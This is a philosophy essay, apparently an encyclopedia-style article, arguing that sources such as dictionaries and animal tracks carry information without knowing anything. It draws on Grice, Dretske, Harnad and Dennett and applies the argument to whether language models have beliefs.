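# Carrying Information and Having Knowledge: Why a Dictionary or a Track in the Snow Knows Nothing

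## The objection and the ideas it relies on

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it and how they get it. People get much of their knowledge from others who already have it, as when a doctor tells a patient that a mole is harmless. They also get it from things that have none. A reader looks up "vixen" in a dictionary and learns that a vixen is a female fox. A walker sees a line of small prints across a snowy field and learns that a fox crossed in the night. Both used a source of information, which is anything, alive or not, whose state lets someone find out that something is so. But neither the dictionary nor the track knows the fact that the person learned from it.

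Hardly anyone would quarrel with that. The examples matter because they make trouble for a tempting argument that something has beliefs. Let X be any source of information:

1. X reliably gives us correct answers about a topic.
2. Whatever reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Whatever knows something believes it.
4. So X has beliefs.

People often reason this way about each other. If a colleague keeps answering questions about French cinema correctly, they evidently know about the subject, and so have beliefs about it. Philosophers have recently applied the same reasoning to language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a book defending the view that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, includes versions of steps 2 and 3 among its premises.

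In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) object that the argument is too simple, and they use a dictionary and tracks in the snow to explain why. They say it fails to distinguish between our learning something with the help of X and X knowing it. The sentence "the dictionary taught me that a vixen is a female fox" describes a change in the reader, and it can be true whether or not the dictionary knew anything.

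If X is a good dictionary, step 1 is true of it. If step 2 were true as well, the dictionary would know what its words mean, and by step 3 it would believe that they mean this, which is absurd. Most philosophers accept step 3, so they would have to reject step 2. But the objection works whichever step is false. A dictionary gives correct answers and has no beliefs, so steps 2 and 3 cannot both be true in every case, and the argument from correct answers to belief fails.

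Cappelen and Dever's version of step 2 requires correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic. The dictionary is the better counterexample to this wording, because it settles tens of thousands of questions, while a line of prints settles only a few (what kind of animal it was, which way it went, perhaps how recently). But someone might reply that the dictionary's definitions come from the knowledge of the people who compiled it, and that the only mistake in step 2 is to attribute that knowledge to the dictionary. The track avoids this reply, because the fox had no thought of informing anyone, and the walker still learns from its prints.

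### Proposition, belief and knowledge

In the sense at issue, people believe or know propositions, which are roughly what sentences express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. Philosophers use the letter p to stand for any proposition.

To believe p is to take p to be the case. Belief requires neither reflection nor doubt, though the word sometimes suggests them. Most people believe that they have a head, and go for weeks without thinking about it. Beliefs also help to explain what people do. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's entry on belief (2025) in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes that there is one in it. Acting as though p were true is good but not conclusive evidence of believing p.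 Philosophers disagree about whether believing p is nothing more than being disposed to act that way, or whether the disposition is only a sign of the belief. On either view, the connection with action is part of why it sounds absurd to say that a dictionary has beliefs, since a dictionary doesn't act on its entries.

Knowledge here means knowing that something is so, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician, rather than knowing Alyssa herself. On the well-known justified-true-belief account, a person knows that p when p is true, the person believes p, and the person has justification for believing it. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it is not prime. On the usual view, nobody knows something they do not believe. And someone who is convinced for no particular reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers often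 present this account as the traditional one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), that history is partly a convenient fiction, because it was mainly the account's twentieth-century critics who spelled it out.

The most important critic, Edmund Gettier, argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true, and he believes it on good grounds, but he does not know it, because the coins that make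 it true are in his own pocket and he was reasoning about the coins in Jones's.

Cases of this kind are much older than Gettier's paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who look for water on a hot day, see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a study of how language models handle questions about belief and knowledge, notes that epistemologists have not agreed on what else it takes.

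Gettier's attack doesn't affect step 3, because he argued only that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, and this is compatible with knowledge requiring belief. *Belief in the Machine* adopts this requirement as an axiom (if someone knows that p, then they believe that p). It supports the axiom by noting that "I know that p, but I do not believe that p" sounds odd and comes close to contradicting itself. A few philosophers reject the principle, but it is about as widely held as anything in this area.

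His cases also help to identify what the dictionary is missing. Smith was right by luck, but a good dictionary is right about "vixen" and will be right about the next word too. The word "reliably" in step 1 is meant to exclude lucky guesses, and a dictionary meets that requirement better than most people do. If it still knows nothing, more accuracy would not help, because what it lacks is something that takes the definitions to be true.

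### Two ways to defend step 2

A defender of step 2 can deny that dictionaries and tracks answer anything. On this view, answering a question involves understanding what someone has asked and then performing a speech act, which is something a person does by using words, such as asserting or promising. Cappelen and Dever hold that whatever answers questions performs speech acts, and they give examples of things that do not. Trees say nothing to us, and sticks that wash up on a beach in the pattern "Help me!" are not asking for help. They think ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned phrases by a few simple rules, did not say anything either, even if it briefly fooled some people. Presumably a dictionary doesn't perform speech acts either, since its entry for "vixen" was there before the reader opened the book and would have been the same had the reader wanted to know something else.

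This seems right about dictionaries, but it makes step 1 harder to defend. "X gives correct answers" can mean that people can get correct answers out of X. Step 1 is then easy to check, but the dictionary is a counterexample to step 2. The phrase can also mean that X understands questions and tells people the answers. Step 2 is then far more plausible, but anyone who doubted that X had a mind will now doubt step 1, and a long run of correct outputs will not settle the matter, since a dictionary has one too. An argument that uses the first sense in step 1 and the second in step 2 proves nothing. Cappelen and Dever avoid this mistake by saying outright that they start from the more demanding claim that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, which they think people can simply observe. Most of their disagreement with skeptics is about that starting point.

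One can also concede the counterexample and weaken step 2, using the difference between entailment and evidence. One proposition entails another when the first cannot be true and the second false. For example, "Jones will get the job, and Jones has ten coins in his pocket" entails "the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket". Evidence gives a reason to believe something but can mislead. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a man standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He may be innocent, but whoever walks in has a strong reason to think he is the murderer, and the bare possibility of his innocence hardly weakens that reason.

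Cappelen and Dever mean step 2 in this looser way, and describe their case as "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". They claim that correct answers are usually a good sign of knowledge, and defend this by pointing to the ordinary practice of setting exams. One dictionary is enough to refute the claim that correct answers entail knowledge, but not this weaker claim.

The examples keep some force even against the weaker claim, because they are ordinary. Railway timetables, tide tables, thermometers and tree rings are all dependable sources of correct answers, and none of them knows anything. This does not confuse people, because they rarely go by the answers alone. They already know that they are looking at a book or a tree stump, just as they know a good deal about what a human being is before they ask one a question. How much correct answers count as evidence of knowledge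 therefore depends on what else is known about the source, and the hard cases are those where people disagree about what sort of thing the source is.

### The case of language models

A language model is such a case. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, that engineers have trained to predict text. The units of prediction are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, the network assigns a probability to each candidate for the token that comes next:

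P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model produces whole sentences by choosing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. In pre-training, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of the model's outputs to guide the training.

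Some researchers who study these systems use "know" in a way that in effect assumes step 2. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces one influential usage to a 2019 paper by Petroni and others, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". This test is weaker than step 1, which required reliability, because one correct completion is enough. A model could pass by answering "Berlin" there, even if it answered "Hamburg" when the sentence began "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

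Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and four of them require belief. Researchers who use the completion test meet this requirement by treating the model's prediction as its belief. That may be harmless as a convention for measuring models, but it means the numbered argument can't be used to find out whether they believe anything, because the argument would infer belief from knowledge that was defined by assuming belief.

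The objection from dictionaries and tracks removes one reason for thinking that a language model, or anything else, knows things, but it doesn't show that the model knows nothing. A lexicographer gives the same definitions as the dictionary and does know them, so something that gives correct definitions may or may not have knowledge. To conclude that the model knows nothing, a critic needs the further premise that it is like the dictionary in whatever respect keeps the dictionary from knowing.

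Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, supplies a premise of that kind by arguing that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. Shanahan's claim is about the model itself, as distinct from the larger system that contains it. The claim is much stronger than anything the examples of the dictionary and the track establish. It needs its own defense, since a critic can ask why a system that predicts sequences could not also come to know things while learning to predict them.

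Hofweber and colleagues, who use the dictionary and the tracks against the simple argument, do not go as far as Shanahan. They conclude that models with only pre-training do not in general have beliefs, but that some others might well have them, including models that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness and models that take in the world through a camera. They see a belief as a state that is supposed to be true and has gone wrong if it is false, so their conclusion has little to do with how many answers a model gets right. Pre-training on text does not hold a model's internal states to that standard, even if the text is mostly true, but training that aims at truth may.

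## How a track in the snow carries information

The walker in the snowy field might say that the prints mean a fox went by, and the reader with the dictionary might say that "vixen" means a female fox. Grice (1957) argued in *Meaning* that "mean" has a different sense in each remark, and he called the first sense natural and the second non-natural. In his examples, spots that mean measles have natural meaning, and three rings on the bell of a bus, with which the conductor signals that the bus is full, have non-natural meaning. Non-natural meaning is also called conventional meaning, but Grice avoided that label because some gestures have such meaning without any convention.

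One of Grice's five tests for separating the senses of "mean" concerns truth. It is a contradiction to say that a boy's spots meant measles although he did not have measles, but someone can say that three rings of the bell mean the bus is full and then add that the conductor has made a mistake. Prints are like spots. If a dog made them, they never meant that a fox had crossed, and the walker who thought so misread them.

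The other tests show that a person means something by the rings, but nobody means anything by the spots. We can conclude from the rings that the conductor meant something by them, or at least should have. We can also put their meaning in quotation marks and say that the rings mean "the bus is full", but spots do not mean "he has measles". Natural meaning belongs to facts. The remark about the boy amounts to saying that the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles. "The fact that the bell rang three times means that the bus is full" may also be true, but it is a claim about the ringing as evidence, not about what the rings mean, and it would be false if the conductor were careless.

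Faked evidence has neither natural nor non-natural meaning. Grice imagines someone leaving another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. If the owner is innocent, the handkerchief does not naturally mean that he is the murderer. Grice denies that it has non-natural meaning either, because nobody has told the detective anything. Likewise, fox prints that a practical joker has stamped into the snow may make a walker believe that a fox went by, but they don't mean that in either sense.

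### Dretske's definition of information

These tests sort the cases, but they leave open what has to connect a print with a fox for one to mean the other. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarized an answer from the book he had published two years earlier. A signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when two conditions hold:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

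P(s is F | k) < 1

The signal r can be any event or state, such as a print. In this example, s is the animal that crossed the field, F is a property it may have, such as being a fox, and k is what the person reading the print already knows about the possibilities. The first condition requires that, given the print and this knowledge, the animal is certain to have been a fox. The second requires that the knowledge alone left some chance that it was not. Someone who watched the fox cross therefore gets no information from its prints about whether it was a fox.

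Suppose one animal crossed in the night and, as far as the walker knows, it is equally likely to have been any of eight, including a fox and a dog. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication measures this uncertainty in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so settling a choice among eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Dretske calculated how much information a signal carries by subtracting the uncertainty that remains once the reader has the signal from the initial uncertainty. A print that only a fox could leave removes all the uncertainty, so it carries 3 − 0 = 3 bits. A blurred print that a fox and a dog are equally likely to leave reduces the eight possibilities to two. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the print carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

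If the walker knows that the only dog in the area spent the night indoors, she starts with just seven possibilities, and the blurred print leaves only the fox.

| Print | Walker's knowledge | P(fox) before | P(fox) after | Bits | Carries the information that it was a fox? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, only a fox fits | Eight animals possible | 1/8 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Blurred, fits fox or dog | Eight animals possible | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | No |
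| Blurred, fits fox or dog | Dog ruled out, seven possible | 1/7 | 1 | about 2.8 | Yes |

The number of bits does not specify what the information is. In the second row, the print carries the information that the animal was a fox or a dog, the probability of which has risen from 1/4 to 1. Dretske insisted on distinguishing the amount of information from its content. Shannon's theory deals mainly with averages over all the signals a channel might transmit. Amounts of information can be averaged, but there is no average of the information that one's grandmother had a stroke and the information that one's daughter is getting married.

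As the last two rows show, two people can look at the same blurred print, but only one of them may learn that a fox went by. Dretske gives an example from chess. A player who finds out that the opponent's knight is not on one square gets the information that it is on another only if the player already knows that the remaining squares it could have moved to are occupied.

Knowing the possibilities is different from knowing how to read the signal. In *The Metaphysics of Information*, Dretske describes a novice in a laboratory who watches litmus paper change color but does not know that this has anything to do with acidity. The information is there, but the novice cannot extract it. Nor can a walker who has never learned what a fox's foot looks like extract the information in a perfect fox print.

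Information in this sense cannot be false, since nothing carries the information that a fox went by unless a fox did. Dretske thinks the phrase "false information" no more shows that some information is false than "decoy duck" shows that some ducks are made of wood. But a sign can match the facts without carrying information about them. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, and nobody can learn the time from it even then. Likewise, if snow falls from a branch and leaves a dent like a fox's print, the dent carries no information about foxes, even if a fox did cross the field that night.

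The clock and the dent fail because they do not depend on the facts in question. Dretske's thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room but not of someone else's, even if both rooms are at 72°F, because only a change in his room would change the reading. In a second version of the definition, he required a law of nature or logic to guarantee that s is F, given the signal. This requirement is hard to reconcile with tracks, because what a print indicates depends on which animals live nearby. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, imagines footprints that make it much more likely that there are quail in a forest. If the forest also had many pheasants with the same feet, identical footprints would be much weaker evidence of quail. Dretske later required only that something, whether a law or not, explain why the signal and the fact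 keep occurring together.

### Is a probability of 1 too much to ask?

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, suppose 0.9 were enough. A print might make it 0.91 probable that the animal was a fox and 0.91 probable that it was heading north. If these are independent, the probability that it was a fox heading north is about 0.83, so the print would carry both pieces of information separately but not together. Second, a lower threshold would break his "xerox principle", the principle that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect photograph of a print should carry whatever information the print does about the fox, but in a chain of two links of 0.91 each, the probability from one end to the other can fall below 0.9. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red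 balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that this person nevertheless has the information that it is red.

Real signals hardly ever meet this standard. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes pointed out that in any real experiment a Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms. By Dretske's definition, a click would then not carry the information that a particle had arrived, and Suppes found it absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. He also accepted that a conclusion resting on several uncertain premises is less certain than any one of them, and that information decays as people copy it and pass it on, two results that Dretske wanted to avoid. This seems right. The bag of balls is a better argument for Dretske's standard, but it shows only that a signal which leaves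 room for doubt does not provide knowledge, and "information" may name something less than knowledge.

Dretske replied to such worries that we always hold some conditions fixed when we work out the probabilities. He called these "channel conditions". The spring in a meter could suddenly weaken, but as long as it is in fact stable, engineers do not count that possibility as noise in the reading. He compared this with calling a refrigerator empty, which would never be true if we counted molecules of air. In the snowy field, one channel condition might be that nobody is making prints with a stuffed fox's paw. Dretske admitted that what we hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

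The reply works for far-fetched possibilities but not for common ones. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino gives the example of children who ring a doorbell and run away. Because of such pranks, a ring does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door, even if we ignore faulty wiring. Similarly, a fox-sized track does not make it certain that a fox passed, because some dogs have feet of the same size.

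Dretske could accept this and say that a walker does not learn from a blurred print that a fox went by when such dogs are about. That is sensible as a claim about knowledge, but it leaves out many of the ways animals use signs. A hare that responded to foxes only when it was certain one was there would soon be killed. Ruth Millikan argued in *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) that most of what an animal needs to know about its surroundings is not available as information of Dretske's strict kind.

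### Information as a change in probability

Several philosophers have therefore given up the requirement of certainty. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about s's being F, relative to background data d, whenever it changes the probability that s is F:

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

The blurred print raises the probability of a fox from 1/8 to 1/2, so it carries information about a fox even if the walker cannot rule out dogs. Scarantino measures the amount as the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. This gives 3 bits for the clear print and 2 bits for the blurred one, the same as Dretske's measure.

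The two measures differ when the remaining possibilities are unequally likely. Suppose a third print makes a fox 0.9 probable and a dog 0.1. Dretske's measure gives about 2.5 bits for either animal, because the uncertainty it subtracts is an average over both. Scarantino's gives about 2.8 bits for the fox and about −0.3 for the dog. Scarantino's result is better, because the print has slightly lowered the probability of a dog, from 0.125 to 0.1.

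Stegmann distinguishes a change in probability from frequent coincidence. Suppose there is a fox in the field on 70 percent of nights, whether a certain gate is open or shut. The open gate usually coincides with a fox, but it isn't a sign of one. Animals seem sensitive to this difference. Stegmann describes experiments in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla played tones to rats and gave them electric shocks. The rats learned to connect the two almost as well as they could when shocks came with 20 percent of the tones and never without a tone, but they hardly learned to do so when the chance of a shock was 20 percent with or without the tone.

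So the weaker accounts help to explain how animals learn from imperfect signs, which Dretske's definition does not, but they put the tie between information and truth at risk. If a dog leaves a print that looks like a fox's, the print still raises the probability that a fox went by. Nicholas Shea, who also defends an account based on raised probability, seems committed to saying that the print then carries the false information that a fox went by. Scarantino avoids this by distinguishing information *that* something is so from information *about* it. The dog's print does not carry the information that a fox went by, but it carries information about a fox, because it is true that a fox is now more probable than before.

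Millikan, who had once defended a softer notion of information based on correlation, later rejected accounts of this kind. One of her objections is that some signs occur only once. Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door is a sign that she is home from school, but there is no series of mittens and homecomings from which to calculate a frequency. Another is that a frequency depends on which cases we count. The proportion of such prints that foxes leave may be high in this valley, lower in the county and different again across the continent, and nothing in the snow determines which figure to use.

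Scarantino answers both objections by treating probability as the degree of belief that is reasonable given the signal and the background data, which does not require a series of cases. But a print then carries information only relative to the data of some actual or possible reader. Dretske wanted information to exist in the world whether or not anyone could use it. He thought this was compatible with the k in his definition, which stands for background knowledge, because each piece of that knowledge could be traced to information received earlier. Scarantino notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details of how to do this. In his own view, a print is informative for a particular reader in the way that a tree is climbable for a particular squirrel, which is relative but not a matter of opinion.

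Millikan's other objection concerns truth. She holds that if Johnny's fever comes from flu, it is not a sign of measles, however often fever and measles go together in the area. Scarantino replies with an invented case in which fever raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99 and that of flu only from 0.1 to 0.1001. If the patient turns out to have flu, Millikan must say that the fever was a sign of flu and not of measles, although no doctor could have learned about the flu from it. Millikan's strict notion is closer to the ordinary use of "mean" that Grice described, since nobody would say that the fever meant measles once it was clear that Johnny had flu. It is also the relevant notion for what a walker can come to know from a track. Scarantino's weaker notion is closer to what the walker has good reason to expect.

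Stegmann doubts that scientists always mean raised probability when they speak of information. The vervet monkey's alarm call for eagles raises the probability of an eagle, but also of something with feathers and something with two eyes. Researchers say the call carries information only about an eagle or other aerial predator, apparently because they think that is what it brings to mind in the monkeys that hear it.

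### Why the track knows nothing

Dretske wanted a strict notion of information because he meant to define knowledge with it. On his account, which he limited to knowledge through perception, a person knows that s is F when the information that s is F causes or sustains the person's belief that s is F. For information to cause a belief, the features of the signal that carry the information must produce the belief. He imagines a host whose friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If this pattern makes the host believe that the friend has arrived, the host knows it. If any knock would have had the same effect, and someone else could have been knocking, the host does not know it, even though the friend is there. Similarly, a walker who believes a fox went by whenever he sees a mark in the snow doesn't gain that knowledge from a fox's print.

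This definition does not require justification, and it avoids Gettier's problem. Jones did not get the job, so Smith could not have had the information that he would, and Smith's true conclusion did not come from information. On Dretske's account, nobody can know in advance that a ticket in a fair lottery will lose, however many tickets there are, because a small chance of winning remains. The weaker accounts cannot simply adopt the definition, because a signal can raise the probability of something false. Scarantino accepts that a belief caused by such a signal need not be knowledge.

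Dretske defines knowledge as a belief with the right sort of cause. The print can carry the information that a fox went by, but the snow doesn't know it, because the information causes no belief in the snow. Dretske says much the same about teaching. A teacher reaches a student through sound, light or a written note. None of these has beliefs, so they carry information rather than knowledge. The student gains knowledge only by coming to believe what the teacher has explained.

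A state with the right sort of cause is not knowledge unless it is also a belief. A photograph of the print gets its pattern from the features of the print that carry the information, but it knows nothing. Dretske names two differences between carrying information and believing. A belief that a fox went by can be false, but nothing can carry the information that a fox went by unless one did. Beliefs are also more selective. Anything that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, because the laws of nature rule out water without oxygen, but a child can believe that the glass contains water and have no beliefs about oxygen. In Dretske's view, a state becomes a belief by acquiring, usually through learning, the role of carrying one particular piece of information, and it is false when it fails in that role. A print in the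 snow carries information without having acquired such a role, so it is not a belief.

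## How a dictionary carries information

A dictionary can be wrong in a way that a track cannot. If a dog left the prints, they never meant that a fox went by. But if a lexicographer mistakenly writes that a vixen is a male fox, the entry still means that, even though it is false. Its words have conventional meaning, which comes from people's practices and intentions and does not depend on the facts. Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* gives the example of the sentence "Pigs can fly". It means that pigs can fly, but neither it nor anything else can carry the information that they can, because they can't.

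A true sentence may not carry the information it states. Dretske imagines eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant task. Herman is chosen, and they send their employer a memo that reads "Herman was chosen". If the employees are honest and the messenger is careful, the memo carries the information that Herman was chosen. But suppose the messenger loses the memo, forgets the name, writes down one of the eight at random and happens to write "Herman". The new memo means the same thing and is also true, but given this memo, the probability that Herman was chosen is still 1/8. The employer will believe the memo and be right, but he won't know who was chosen.

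This calculation is the same as the one for the prints in the snow, and it doesn't use the meaning of the words. So a dictionary entry also carries information by depending on the facts. The conventional meaning of its words helps a reader who knows English extract that information.

### From usage to print, and the case of "dord"

A dictionary's entry for "vixen" depends on how people use the word. According to Merriam-Webster's *'Dord'*, the company's entries rest on substantial evidence of words in published, edited text. A definer studies the evidence, learns what the word means and drafts a definition. Other editors check it, and a printer reproduces it. If each step depends properly on the one before, the printed entry carries information about usage. Unlike the fox's track, the entry carries its information through somebody's beliefs, since a definer who thought that vixens were male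 would have written a different definition.

In 1934, the second edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary* listed "dord" as a word in physics and chemistry meaning density, though the company's files held no examples of the word in use. Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* traces the error to a slip of paper dated July 31, 1931, on which a chemistry consultant had typed "D or d" to record that the letter can stand for "density". The company required spaces between the letters of a headword, to leave room for stress marks and syllable breaks, so whoever handled the slip took "D or d" for a single word and marked it for bold type. Another editor added a pronunciation, but the entry had no etymology. In a 1954 article quoted by Snopes, Philip Gove, who edited the dictionary's third edition, wrote that a proofreader had the last chance to catch the mistake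 but was less alert than usual.

An editor discovered the error in 1939 and marked the correction as urgent, but Merriam-Webster did not make the change until 1947. Snopes gives the life of the entry as five years, which is only the time it took to find the mistake.

The entry had a clear meaning that any reader of English could understand. But it was false, so it did not carry the information that "dord" meant density. It did carry information about the people who made the dictionary. To someone who knew how the company worked, a headword with no etymology and no examples on file was a sign, in Grice's natural sense, that somebody had made a mistake.

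Perhaps nobody had ever believed the entry. The consultant believed, correctly, that "D" could stand for density. The person who misread the slip presumably took "dord" for a word, but may have marked up the letters without thinking about its meaning, and the pronunciation editor only had to decide how it would sound. If so, the dictionary was not even passing on its makers' false belief, and it would be strange to say that the book had one of its own. Although we say that the dictionary was wrong, the mistake belongs to the people who misread the slip and let it through, and the entry counts as a mistake only because they were trying to report how people use words.

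The case also shows that a dictionary's subject matter is unusual in depending on how people use words. Dretske points out that people could collectively change what the word "smoke" means, but not what smoke itself is a sign of. Similarly, a dog's print remains a dog's however many walkers mistake it for a fox's. But the entry for "dord" would have become true if physicists and chemists had picked the word up from the dictionary. According to Smithsonian magazine's *As “Dord” Shows, Being in the Dictionary Doesn’t Always Mean Something’s a Word*, none of them had ever used it. Gove thought it a bit of a pity that the editors had removed the entry.

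### Does one false entry spoil the others?

Most readers of the 1934 dictionary would have trusted the entry for "dord" as readily as the one for "vixen", so one might doubt whether they learned anything from either. A version of Dretske's memo example raises the same worry. The employees want to spare Barbara, who is in delicate health, so they agree to write "Herman" if the lot falls on her. A memo that names Herman could then result from either Herman's or Barbara's selection, and the average amount of information in a memo drops from 3 bits to 2.75. Suppose Nancy is selected and the memo names her. Only her selection could have produced that memo. Does the employer know that Nancy was selected, given that he would have been just as trusting if the memo had wrongly named Herman?

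The answer depends on which signals we count when judging the source's reliability. If we count only memos that name Nancy, there is no room for error. If we count every memo the employer would have trusted, the source is slightly unreliable, and someone who insists on certainty will say that the employer does not know. In support of the stricter answer, Dretske describes a meter that is accurate below 100 and erratic above it. A user who doesn't know this seems not to learn the true value even from a correct reading of 84. Dretske took the more lenient view in his 1981 book, but in *Epistemology and Information* he leaves the choice open and says that the mathematical theory of communication does not settle it.

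The lenient view is easier to accept for dictionaries than for the meter. On the strict view, a single misread slip would have kept every trusting reader of that edition from learning what any word meant. The meter, however, goes wrong over a whole range of readings, and only luck keeps its user out of that range.

### What the reader must already understand

A reader who finds "vixen" defined as "a female fox" learns what the word means only if she knows what "female" and "fox" mean. She can look those up too, but their definitions consist of more words. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, illustrates the difficulty with an adult who speaks only English and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads to other strings, and she never reaches anything she understands.

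Harnad calls this task difficult, but not impossible. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages, and codebreakers have read secret messages, with little more to work from. They succeeded because they already had a language and experience of the world. For example, they could count how often each sign occurred and guess what an enemy government was likely to be writing about. Similarly, someone who finds a page of sums in unfamiliar numerals may work out which numeral is which if she already knows arithmetic.

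In Harnad's second version, someone has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary. He considers this impossible, even if the learner also had all of Chinese literature. His sample entry defines the Chinese word for "zebra" using the words for "horse" and "stripes". A person who has learned from experience to recognize horses and stripes, and knows the words for them, could use this definition to identify a zebra the first time she saw one. For someone without that experience, the entry only connects one shape on the page with two others. *Symbol grounding and the origin of language* adds that dictionaries have a core of relatively concrete words, which people learn early and by direct experience.

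A dictionary's readers therefore supply the connection between the word "horse" and horses. Harnad concludes that the symbols in a book have no meaning of their own and get their meaning from the meanings in our heads.

### Derived and original meaning

The philosopher John Haugeland drew a general distinction of this kind between derived and original meaning. Writing and smoke signals have derived meaning, because they mean something only through the people who make or use them. Original meaning does not come from anything else. Philosophers usually draw this distinction in terms of "intentionality", their word for being about something. John Searle, who calls the original kind "intrinsic", used the contrast to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined answering messages in Chinese, a language he does not know, by following rules about the shapes of the characters.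 His answers would make sense to Chinese readers, but he would not understand them.

A dictionary's meaning looks derived from the people who use the language. The letters "gift" mean a present in an English dictionary and poison in a German one, and the difference comes from the practices of English and German speakers, not from anything in the ink. The meaning of a lexicographer's thought that a vixen is a female fox doesn't seem derived in this way, because nobody had to give the thought that meaning before she could think it.

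Daniel Dennett argues that what a device's internal state means depends on how the device is used. His example is the coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. We can say that this state means "quarter", and that the detector makes an error when a worthless metal disk sets it off. Panama has issued quarter-balboa coins that such machines could not distinguish from American quarters. If a drinks company in Panama uses the detector in its own machines, the same state comes to mean "quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the detector has changed, and it is now an error when an American quarter sets it off.

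Dennett's opponents can accept all of this, since they think the detector has only derived meaning anyway. So he asks them to imagine a much more capable machine, a robot that must protect someone hibernating inside it for about four hundred years because she wants to see the twenty-fifth century. It must find energy, avoid danger, compete or cooperate with other robots, and make new plans when circumstances change. If artifacts can have only derived meaning, then this robot's meaning is derived, however well it manages, because it exists to serve her purposes. But on Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, we are also survival machines, built by natural selection to preserve our genes. Dennett concludes that our meaning is derived too, and that a shopping list in the head has no more original meaning than one on paper. Nanay (2006) observes that this is a surprising way to defend the possibility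 of thinking computers. Defenders usually argue that a computer's meaning need not be derived, whereas Dennett argues that ours is.

The weak point in this reply is the word "derived". A dictionary derives its meaning from people who mean something by their words. Natural selection may explain how our thoughts came to have meaning, but they can't have derived it in the same way, because natural selection doesn't mean anything. Dennett himself says that it represents nothing. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett, holds that languages and street signs get their meaning from thoughts. It adds that if thoughts got theirs from language instead, then language would have underived meaning. In both cases, something has meaning that it didn't derive from anything else.

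Dennett argues more persuasively that if a history of selection and use can give meaning to the states of a brain, it is hard to see why something similar could never do the same for an artifact. But a dictionary's meaning still comes from its makers and readers.

### How much this explains

A dictionary's entries have derived meaning, which people supply. The entries would mean the same whether or not the dictionary believed anything, so we cannot infer its beliefs from them. But derived meaning alone does not show that the dictionary has no beliefs. A lexicographer might have the definition of "vixen" tattooed on her arm. The tattoo's meaning is derived, but she still knows that a vixen is a female fox. To say that a dictionary has *only* derived meaning is to say that it has nothing comparable to her mind, and that claim needs support beyond the fact that the print's meaning is derived.

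Having meaning that isn't derived from something else is not enough for knowledge either. The snow knows nothing, even though the fox's prints in it have natural meaning whatever anyone thinks about them.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, goes further and argues that the distinction between derived and underived content is not important for understanding cognition. He relies on a concession by Adams and Aizawa, who hold that cognition requires underived content but grant that derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content. This concession suggests that we should also look at what a state does when deciding whether it is a belief, though it doesn't show that the origin of the state's meaning is irrelevant.

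Haugeland noticed a similar difference between books and the robots of the future. Nothing in a book responds to the words on its pages, which is one reason we take the author, not the book, to be saying something. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and revise them when it found evidence against them. A chemist who believed the entry for "dord" would have tried the word on colleagues, got blank looks, and dropped it. The entry had no effect on anything else in the dictionary, and it stayed there for eight years after an editor found the mistake.

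## Learning facts from sources that do not know them

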